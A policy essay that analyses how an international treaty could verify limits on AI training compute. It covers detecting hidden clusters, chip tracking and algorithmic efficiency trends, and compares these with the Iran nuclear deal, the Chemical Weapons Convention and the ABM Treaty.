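In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that nobody declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the clusters that matter get smaller, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to rule out. Verifiers could still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if the owners made no special effort to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly gets much harder.

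The difference comes mainly from cooling. A 10-megawatt site usually has large cooling towers or chillers of a kind that is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, but the site needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and a site with 100 has nothing distinctive outside the building.

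The main test of this reasoning used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest size the program can detect could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence of the detection rate for small sites. A program that finds 30% of them would still miss all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 24%).

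False alarms matter as well as misses. Suppose a country has a million buildings of a plausible size and a program wrongly flags one in a thousand. That would leave 1,000 buildings to rule out, while MIRI's draft treaty allows 20 short-notice visits a year in each country. Analysts would have to eliminate nearly all of them by other means before any visits.

Electricity records can help find a hidden cluster that draws 10 megawatts, but not one that is much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Other sites, including factories and 137 American cryptocurrency mines, have similar loads. Analysts could work through a list of that length. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much power as a site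 with 100 H100s.

All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could not fully rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger one difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the detection floor of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies have better images and human informants, and they found Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before it opened. MIRI is somewhat more hopeful and treats 1,000 chips as the size at which detection becomes uncertain. The detection floor therefore plausibly ranges from about 1,000 H100-equivalents for a careless owner to 100,000 for a determined state.

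### Chips without a known owner

Verifiers can also start from sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

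They use the million chips as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose because the chips presumably belong to many unconnected owners. It also gives little reassurance about small sites, since a million chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips or 1,000 sites of 1,000.

Less is also known about where chips are than about who owns them. When Epoch AI had traced 78% of the chips to owners, its catalogue of sites covered only 15% of them. Its more recent catalogue covers about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A treaty could narrow this gap quickly by requiring owners to declare where their chips are. Verifiers could then concentrate on chips with no known owner and on owners they had reason to distrust.

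The number of missing chips would stop growing if governments tracked every new one. Tracking new chips is the most practical part of the scheme because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. The search for hidden sites would then only have to account for chips made before the treaty. But that stock grows with every year of delay, and *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it starts.

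Scher and Thiergart think verifiers may need to monitor even relatively small data centres that couldn't do a large run on their own. They expect a state that breaks a treaty to divide the work among several such sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips.

### What a small site could train

The compute formula gives about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for a site of 10,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, and about 10²⁵ for a site of 1,000.

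Anthropic recently gave outsiders a way to judge what these amounts of compute can achieve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) contains the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The company also disclosed that most Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP were among the most capable in the world when they came out. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

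| H100s | Power | FLOP in a year | For comparison | Could verifiers find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Just above the training limit in MIRI's draft | Probably not from outside |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Twice the compute of gpt-oss-120B | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | More than most Claude models released in 2026 | Probably, unless a state hides it |
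| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | Twice the compute of Grok 4 | Very likely, though not certain if a state hides it |

A barely detectable site could do as much arithmetic in a year as Anthropic used for most of its recent models. backslashN calls this really bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute.

Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, points out in reply that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that methods developed since would cut this to about 10²⁶. If the guess is right, 10,000 H100s would need 11 months to train a model at the level of Fable 5, and 1,000 H100s would need nine years. Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model now on sale, would take longer.

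Nesov argues more broadly that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows. If they need 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site of 10,000 H100s is too small by a factor of nine. If 10²⁵ is enough, 1,000 H100s could produce them in a year, and verifiers might well miss a site of that size. *The Closing Window* also defines dangerous models broadly, including those that could substantially speed up AI research and those that someone could modify to cause great harm. Both kinds may need less compute than a model that can cause a catastrophe unaided.

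Anthropic no longer regards 10²⁶ FLOP as a sufficient threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said a rule based on this figure alone could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 the company has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish was discussing rules for companies that operate openly. Using the lower threshold to search for hidden sites would make the search much harder, because about 900 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

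### How fast the requirement falls

How soon smaller clusters become dangerous depends on how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated this rate by placing 179 models on a single capability scale, based on their scores on 38 tests. The method assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. The compute needed to reach a given point on the scale fell about sixfold each year. More direct comparisons between models gave reductions of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but Ho and colleagues consider that method unreliable.

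Other estimates are just as wide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold gain each year, and *The Closing Window* gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. The table shows how long the owner of a small cluster would need to wait before a year-long training run could match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today.

| H100s | Twofold a year | Threefold | Sixfold | Tenfold |
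|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 100 | 6.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 16 | 9.2 years | 5.8 years | 3.5 years | 2.8 years |

These waits are probably too short for the smallest clusters, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds evidence that such improvements are important in practice, and attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two of them: the switch to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of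 training data.

The owner of 16 or 100 chips would therefore benefit less from each year's improvements than the table assumes. This limits a site of 10,000 H100s much less, because a year-long run there is as large as the runs leading developers design their methods for.

The computing capacity of the smallest detectable site is also likely to rise, because satellites and electricity records reveal how much electricity a site uses, and chips are getting more efficient. If efficiency keeps improving at the recent rate, a 10-megawatt site could have more than 50,000 H100-equivalents in five years. Chip tracking would matter a great deal here, since an undeclared site that couldn't get new chips would be stuck with its old ones.

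### Using models that already exist

The operators of a hidden cluster could run an existing model, either stolen or released for anyone to download, instead of training one from scratch. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. The weights (the trained parameters) of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, so it can hold such a model.

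A small cluster can run far fewer copies than a large one, though. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a model uses 50 billion parameters at a time and the chips reach 10% of their peak rate, 16 H100s produce

**16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 50 billion) ≈ 16,000 tokens a second**

That is enough for about 120 copies, each running at around 130 tokens a second. That many copies could be worrying if a single one could do serious harm. They would matter less for a task such as AI research, where a large site could run tens of thousands of times as many copies and test their ideas in large experiments.

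Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, is the second way to use someone else's work. It needs much less compute than the original training because the model has already learned most of what it knows. Kaplan's published data suggest that later training can improve a model a lot. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with the same pretraining loss rose from 130 to 140.5. Most of these gains presumably came from reinforcement learning. Neither set of figures includes the compute used in the later stages, so they do not show whether a small cluster could produce similar improvements.

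*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts this route by prohibiting the use of more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, according to the summary in *How to Catch a GPU*. Sixteen H100s would reach that amount in about seven months at 35% utilisation, or in ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the rule without anybody noticing. *A Narrow Path* sets no compute threshold for such modifications and requires a licence for any that increase a model's capabilities. Compliance with that rule is even harder to check from outside.

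The third way is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's answers. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of such answers would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about a year. The small model is normally still weaker than the one it imitates, but it can be much better than a model trained on ordinary text with the same compute.

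No limit on the size of training sites can do much about these three routes. To control them, governments would need to check what small clusters are running, which *The Closing Window* considers far harder than restricting training. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either, because a government could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

But all three routes depend on a strong model that someone else trained. If a treaty stopped the training of stronger models, the owner of a small cluster could copy, adapt or imitate only models that already existed. This is a good reason to agree on limits before any developer trains a model that would be dangerous if stolen. It also makes securing existing weights as important to the treaty as finding hidden chips.

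### What a hidden project would lack

The comparison with Claude probably exaggerates what a hidden site could do, because the final training run is only part of the computing that goes into a model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists the other work that improves capabilities: experiments with algorithms and data, generating and filtering training material, and the use of AI models by a company's researchers. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though single training runs have become a poor guide to capability. Anthropic can train good models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP partly because it has used a great deal of other compute to learn how.

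Suppose the final run accounts for a tenth of a project's total. A model with a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 10²⁷ FLOP altogether, and 10,000 H100s would need about nine years. A long project is also easier to catch. If verifiers had a 20% chance of finding the site each year, the chance that they would do so within nine years is

**1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87%**

The 20% and the one-tenth share are only assumptions, but they show why the amount of research matters to a verifier. A project that copied known methods could skip most of the experiments. If it needed one year to prepare and one to train, the chance of discovery would fall to 36%. The need for research compute is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a hidden project could overtake the leading developers, but a weak reason to doubt that it could reproduce what they did a year or two earlier, especially if they have published their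 methods.

Hiring researchers in secret would also be difficult. *The Closing Window* notes that few researchers can push the frontier forward, so other governments might notice if a state hired several of the best. Regular interviews with researchers could make such hiring harder to hide. A hidden project would also lack the data that companies collect from users and buy from specialists. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with tasks for a model to attempt and a way to score the results. Many people have to build and check these environments.

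A determined state could overcome some of these obstacles. It can assign its own experts and take data from its own companies, and a smaller site needs fewer people who could report it. AI is also reducing the need for scarce experts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If a hidden project could run such a system, monitoring human researchers would reveal less. An isolated group with a few thousand chips would still find it very hard to match companies that have a hundred times as many. But a lack of staff and data is more likely to delay a well-funded state than to stop it.

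### Would lawful developers get there first?

The most reassuring argument is that companies with large sites would probably develop a dangerous capability before a small hidden project did, and would do so in the open or at least in view of their governments. Others could then study it and prepare. For instance, if a new model could find flaws in widely used software, defenders could use it to fix them before a hidden project had a similar model.

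The length of this warning depends on how the leaders use their compute. Colossus 2 has about 150 times the capacity of a site with 10,000 H100s. If a leading developer used all of it for one run, and efficiency tripled each year, a hidden site would need about four and a half years to catch up. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would need less than three. But if the leader's best model took only 10²⁶ FLOP, the hidden site would already have enough compute for the final run. The leader would then be ahead only in research, and espionage or published papers could quickly reduce that lead.

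A treaty that restricts lawful developers shortens the warning further, by an amount that depends on the type of restriction. *A Narrow Path* would limit each lawful site to about 10,000 H100s, so a lawful developer with one site would have no more compute than a hidden site at the detection floor. It could stay ahead on compute only by combining several sites, up to the plan's ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. The ban is set at nine times what the hidden site performs in a year, which gives the lawful developer a lead of two years if efficiency triples annually, or about 15 months if it rises sixfold.

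MIRI's draft would go further and forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do a hundred times as much in a year. Lawful companies could still use the models they had already trained, so they would not fall behind at once. The hidden site would need 4.6 years to match Grok 4's training compute if its methods stayed the same. If its methods became three times as efficient each year, its operators could wait 17 months, train for a year and get the same result after about two and a half years in total. From then on, the hidden project would reach each new capability first, and nobody else would have had a chance to study it.

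The reply therefore fails as a long-term defence of a treaty that halts lawful development. Existing models would give governments perhaps two or three years to prepare, but only for capabilities they had already seen.

But the treaty would also slow the hidden project, because its operators could no longer copy improvements from an active industry. MIRI's draft prohibits research that makes training more efficient, partly for this reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growth in compute may have driven much of past algorithmic progress. If so, improvements would arrive more slowly once developers stopped building larger models. Threefold annual gains would be a pessimistic assumption for a small isolated team under an effective ban, though nobody has measured what such a team could achieve.

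Other proposals try to preserve the lead. Under Plan A, as backslashN describes it, lawful developers would keep advancing and publish their algorithmic improvements, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Lawful developers would have to progress fast enough to stay ahead of what unmonitored chips could do. Anthropic's disclosure makes this harder, and another commenter infers that the pause in Plan A would have to be shorter than its designers hoped.

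Governments could also halt commercial training but let one closely monitored international project study stronger models. That would restore some of the warning, but the project would have to create the models that the treaty was meant to prevent, and a thief could steal one by copying a terabyte of data.

Without a lead of this kind, a halt depends on finding hidden sites and keeping their methods from improving. Suppose dangerous capabilities take 10²⁷ FLOP today, nine times what 10,000 H100s can do in a year. For that margin to last a decade, efficiency could improve by no more than

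**9.2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 25% a year**

The slowest of the historical estimates is a doubling every year, which would use up the margin in a little over three years.

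## What do limits on enrichment and chemical plants show?

Governments have limited the size of particular facilities before. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the number of centrifuges at one uranium enrichment plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the equipment in one small plant per country, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited launchers and radars at missile-defence sites. All three agreements also restricted how many such sites a country could have, but the proposed ceilings on AI sites do not limit their number.

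### Iran's centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. A plant connects many centrifuges in "cascades" that pass the gas from one machine to the next.

Iran agreed the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its main limits on enrichment were:

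| Applied to | Limit | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest model, the IR-1 | 10 |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material; 1,044 IR-1s, idle or used for other elements | 15 |
| Whole country | Enrichment at Natanz only | 15 |
| Whole country | Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 |
| Whole country | A stockpile of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67% | 15 |

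Fordow had held about 2,700 centrifuges, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the earlier stockpile at 10,000 kg.

Engineers measure the output of an enrichment plant in separative work units. Uranium takes more units per kilogram the further a plant enriches it. One kilogram at 3.67% takes about 4.7 units if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. The total is

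**separative work = number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge each year × years**

An IR-1 centrifuge does very roughly one unit of separative work a year, so 5,060 of them do about 5,000, whether they are in one plant or five. Separative work adds up across sites just as computing does, and it is even easier to split. One plant can enrich uranium part of the way and send it to another by lorry, while AI sites have to keep exchanging updates. A cap on Natanz alone would not have limited Iran's enrichment, but the deal also banned Iran from enriching anywhere else.

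The stockpile limit covered enrichment work that Iran had already done. A stock of 300 kg of hexafluoride contains about 200 kg of uranium, and enriching that much to 3.67% takes about 940 units of work, which the capped plant at Natanz could do in about ten weeks. If the earlier 10,000 kg was all at 3.67%, enriching it took about 31,000 units, or six years of work at the same plant. The nearest equivalent in AI is trained models, and a limit on sites does not cover models that already exist.

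The deal also kept better machines from weakening the cap. Iran could replace a failed IR-1 only with another IR-1. A similar AI treaty would allow a site a fixed number of H100s and no newer chips. But after eight years, Iran could start to build and store up to 200 a year of each of two advanced centrifuge models, at first without the rotors they need to work. The Bipartisan Policy Center objected that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" when the first limits expired.

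### How inspectors checked the deal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could visit Natanz and Fordow every day. It used electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Iran also agreed to raise the number of inspectors cleared to work there to between 130 and 150.

Inspectors were also to monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and to count and number its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. Iran also had to declare the machines that made these parts. To run a secret enrichment plant, it would therefore have needed secret sources of uranium and centrifuges as well as a hidden building. A registry of AI chips relies on the same reasoning, but it would cover only equipment, since AI training has no equivalent of uranium ore.

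Under the Iran nuclear deal, if the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, Iran could delay access for up to 24 days: 14 for talks with the agency, 7 for the deal's joint commission and 3 to carry out the commission's advice. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. MIRI's draft AI treaty gives the United States and China the power to block visits. A delay of weeks is tolerable for uranium because it leaves particles that inspectors can detect long afterwards. An AI treaty would need much faster access because chips leave no such residue.

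The deal also made it easy to bring back UN sanctions. After a complaint, they returned unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore them by vetoing that resolution. An AI treaty could copy this rule so that a powerful member couldn't block penalties against itself or an ally.

### What happened after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019, resumed enrichment at Fordow that November and began enriching to 60% in April 2021.

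In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites the same month. Iran soon stopped cooperating with the IAEA, saying the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. UN sanctions resolutions came back into force that autumn. A new war began in February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes on nuclear facilities.

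EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of its most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025, and cannot establish its current size or location. A June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports that talks had stalled over the stockpile by late November.

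In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by a vote of 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Iran replied that any non-compliance resulted from the attacks. The four governments behind the resolution argue in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors could visit only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter.

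On 12 June 2025, Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Inspectors could measure compliance with the 2015 limits, which held for about three and a half years before failing for political reasons. The cap at Natanz would in any case have expired in January 2026. Once Iran withdrew its consent, outsiders could not check site limits or national totals, and bombing the plants did not establish what had happened to the uranium. An AI treaty that collapsed would leave a similar problem, made harder because anyone who held a dangerous model could copy it.

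### How Fordow came to light

Fordow shows that finding an undeclared site can depend on national intelligence agencies. Iran built the enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. In September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building a new enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had known of the site for some time.

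The agencies had watched the tunnels for several years, but a tunnel can have many uses, so they waited for other evidence that these were for enrichment. Inspectors visited in October 2009 and found no centrifuges installed. They obtained commercial satellite images that showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, but Iran had told them work on the plant started in 2007.

States therefore found the site more than two years before it began to enrich uranium. This is encouraging for verification, but it is one case, and nobody can count the secret plants that intelligence agencies missed. The agencies were also focused on a single country whose nuclear programme they already distrusted.

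An AI site's size would reveal less about its purpose than an enrichment plant's does, but its power use would make it easier to detect. Fordow's size was suspicious because the plant was far too small to fuel a power reactor, whereas a building with 3,000 AI chips could belong to a bank, a university or a small cloud company. However, 3,000 H100s need about 3 megawatts, while centrifuges use so little electricity that a plant like Fordow hardly stands out on a power grid.

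### One small chemical plant per country

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for limiting both the size of equipment and its layout. It lists the most dangerous substances in Schedule 1, which covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no other use. Countries may make them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets these limits:

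| Applied to | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Yes |
| Single small-scale facility | No vessel above 100 litres; 500 litres in total; no continuous operation | Yes |
| One other facility for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
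| Laboratories | Less than 100 g a year each, and none for protective purposes | No |

Vessels of 5 litres or less do not count towards the 500-litre total.

The ban on continuous operation restricts how a plant connects its equipment. In batch production, workers fill a vessel, let the chemicals react and empty it before starting again. In a continuous process, ingredients flow in at one end and the product flows out at the other, so a small vessel can produce a great deal. A limit on volume alone would therefore only weakly restrict output if a plant switched to continuous production.

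Limits on AI chips have a similar gap, which is why the American proposal for a fixed set of 256 chips also restricted their connections to other chips. But an inspector can see the pipes and pumps that a continuous chemical plant needs, while a data centre has thousands of ordinary cables, and software can sometimes change what they carry.

A government must send the convention's inspectorate a detailed technical description of its single small-scale facility, including diagrams and an equipment list, at least 180 days before the facility opens. It must give the same notice of planned changes. Inspectors first check the size of the vessels, then use visits and instruments to check how much the plant makes. They need both checks because a plant that obeys the vessel limits could still exceed one tonne by running enough batches.

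The national total also removes the advantage of splitting production across facilities. A country may have many research facilities making 10 kg a year each, but a hundred of them would use up its whole tonne. The convention exempts laboratories making less than 100 g a year from inspection because inspecting them would not be worth the effort. Each can make less than one ten-thousandth of the national limit, so it can do little harm by comparison. An equivalent threshold for AI would be much riskier, since a cluster too small to find might still run a dangerous model.

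The convention is much less strict about chemicals with more commercial uses. Its three schedules roughly follow how much industry uses each substance, and inspectors mainly verify what a plant has declared, according to UK government guidance for companies (2016). The convention does not cap the size of plants that make common industrial chemicals, but plants above certain thresholds have to declare their production and accept inspection. AI chips have more in common with these chemicals than with nerve agents, so the convention is a better precedent for a registration threshold than for a cap on size.

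### Launchers and radar power

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) was meant to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against nuclear missiles. It allowed each country two defended areas with a radius of 150 km, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country.

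Radars around the capital had to be within six circles, each no more than 3 km across. The silo area could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. The treaty also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly, because these would have made a limit on the number of launchers much less effective. Limits on the number of AI chips are similarly weakened when each chip can do more.

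For radars, negotiators used a formula. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), they defined a radar's "potential" as

**potential = average emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres**

Outside the permitted areas, and with a few exceptions, no radar with an electronically steered beam could have an average power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, of more than three million. A radar with an antenna of 100 square metres could emit 30,000 watts on average, and one with 200 square metres only 15,000. This kept designers from using a bigger antenna to get around a limit on power. Total processing performance works in a similar way for AI chips.

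The treaty had no inspectors. Each country relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal anything. Satellites suited these limits because large radars take years to build and launch sites are hard to disguise. A satellite photograph could show roughly how large a radar's antenna was, but not how much power it emitted.

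In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, a use that the treaty's agreed statements exempted from the limit on radar power. Satellites had found the building quickly, but its purpose remained in dispute until 1989, when the Soviet government admitted the violation. An exemption for inference-only data centres would invite the same kind of dispute, and a data centre's use is much easier to change than a radar's.

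The treaty also drew no precise line between defences against long-range missiles, which it limited, and those against shorter-range missiles, which it did not, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*. American and Russian negotiators were still working on the distinction in the 1990s. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left six months later, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records.

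### The number of sites

| Agreement | Limit at the main site | Main sites allowed | National total | Supplies monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | 5,060 centrifuges | One | 300 kg at up to 3.67% | Uranium ore and centrifuge parts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | 500 litres of vessels | One, plus smaller facilities | 1 tonne | Transfers and ingredients, through declarations |
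| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from 1974 | 100 launchers | One | 100 launchers, plus 15 at test ranges | None |

None of these agreements relied on a per-site limit while leaving the number of sites open, so they offer little evidence that such a limit would work alone. They are fairly good evidence that negotiators can combine one with a national total.

A cap of one site per country would be unrealistic for AI, because the United States alone has many very large sites and companies use them for ordinary business. A minimum distance between sites would not be a substitute. The missile treaty required the centres of a country's two defence areas to be at least 1,300 km apart, which helped keep them from merging into a wider defence, but two data centres that far apart can still train the same model.

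### What AI governance writers take from these cases

Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a treaty on AI is not a fantasy, because governments have already accepted inspections, limits on equipment and bans on some research as part of arms control. But Scher warns against treating an AI treaty as a normal measure that governments already know how to carry out.

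Other writers use nuclear institutions as models for AI governance. Ansari describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Ansari also takes a security standard from nuclear inspections, under which monitoring hardware could be breakable as long as any attack left evidence that inspectors could find later. This is a reasonable standard for a treaty whose members want to stay in it. Iran shows its limit, because evidence of tampering is useless if inspectors cannot return to look for it.

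AI compares best on supply monitoring, though this advantage may not last. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main component of nearly all advanced AI chips, whereas uranium deposits exist in many countries.

### Where the comparison fails

Scher lists several differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most advanced AI. The same capabilities that make AI useful can make it dangerous, and people do not yet agree that it is dangerous at all. The money at stake is also much greater. Scher compares the $10 billion market for CFCs, the chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer, with Nvidia's $4 trillion value in 2025. (One figure is for sales and the other for a company's shares, so the true gap is smaller than the 400-fold difference suggests.)

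Iran could buy reactor fuel from Russia, so it lost little electricity under the nuclear deal, and hardly any industry needs nerve agents. A strict per-site limit on AI computing, however, would affect companies in almost every sector. It would therefore face more domestic opposition, and governments would have more reason to grant exemptions.

According to Ansari, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which is at best unrealistic. This objection is stronger against very low thresholds than against limits on large training runs, which still need thousands of specialised chips.

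Proposals to disable AI chips remotely also raise a sovereignty problem. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely. These proposals would give an outside body, or the country that makes the chips, a power that nuclear inspectors never had. A limit that inspectors check with visits and counts avoids this problem and is much closer to the precedents.

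Uranium also leaves evidence that computing does not. Iran's referral in 2026 followed a long investigation into uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant and ask where any missing material went. A chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before, and the resulting model can be sent out of the building over a cable without anything missing from the inventory.

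Scher thinks an AI treaty could be easier to keep than a nuclear one in one respect, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it, while nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. Governments that believed this would have their own reason to comply. The argument is much weaker for AI that is dangerous mainly in the hands of an enemy, and many governments may expect to control whatever they build.

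The hardest difference to design around is the speed of technical change. Physics fixes how much separative work a given amount of enriched uranium takes, so the cap at Natanz could stay at 5,060 IR-1s for ten years and be just as strict at the end. But the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it fell to a third each year for ten years, a cap of 10,000 H100s would have to shrink by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to less than one chip to hold capabilities constant.
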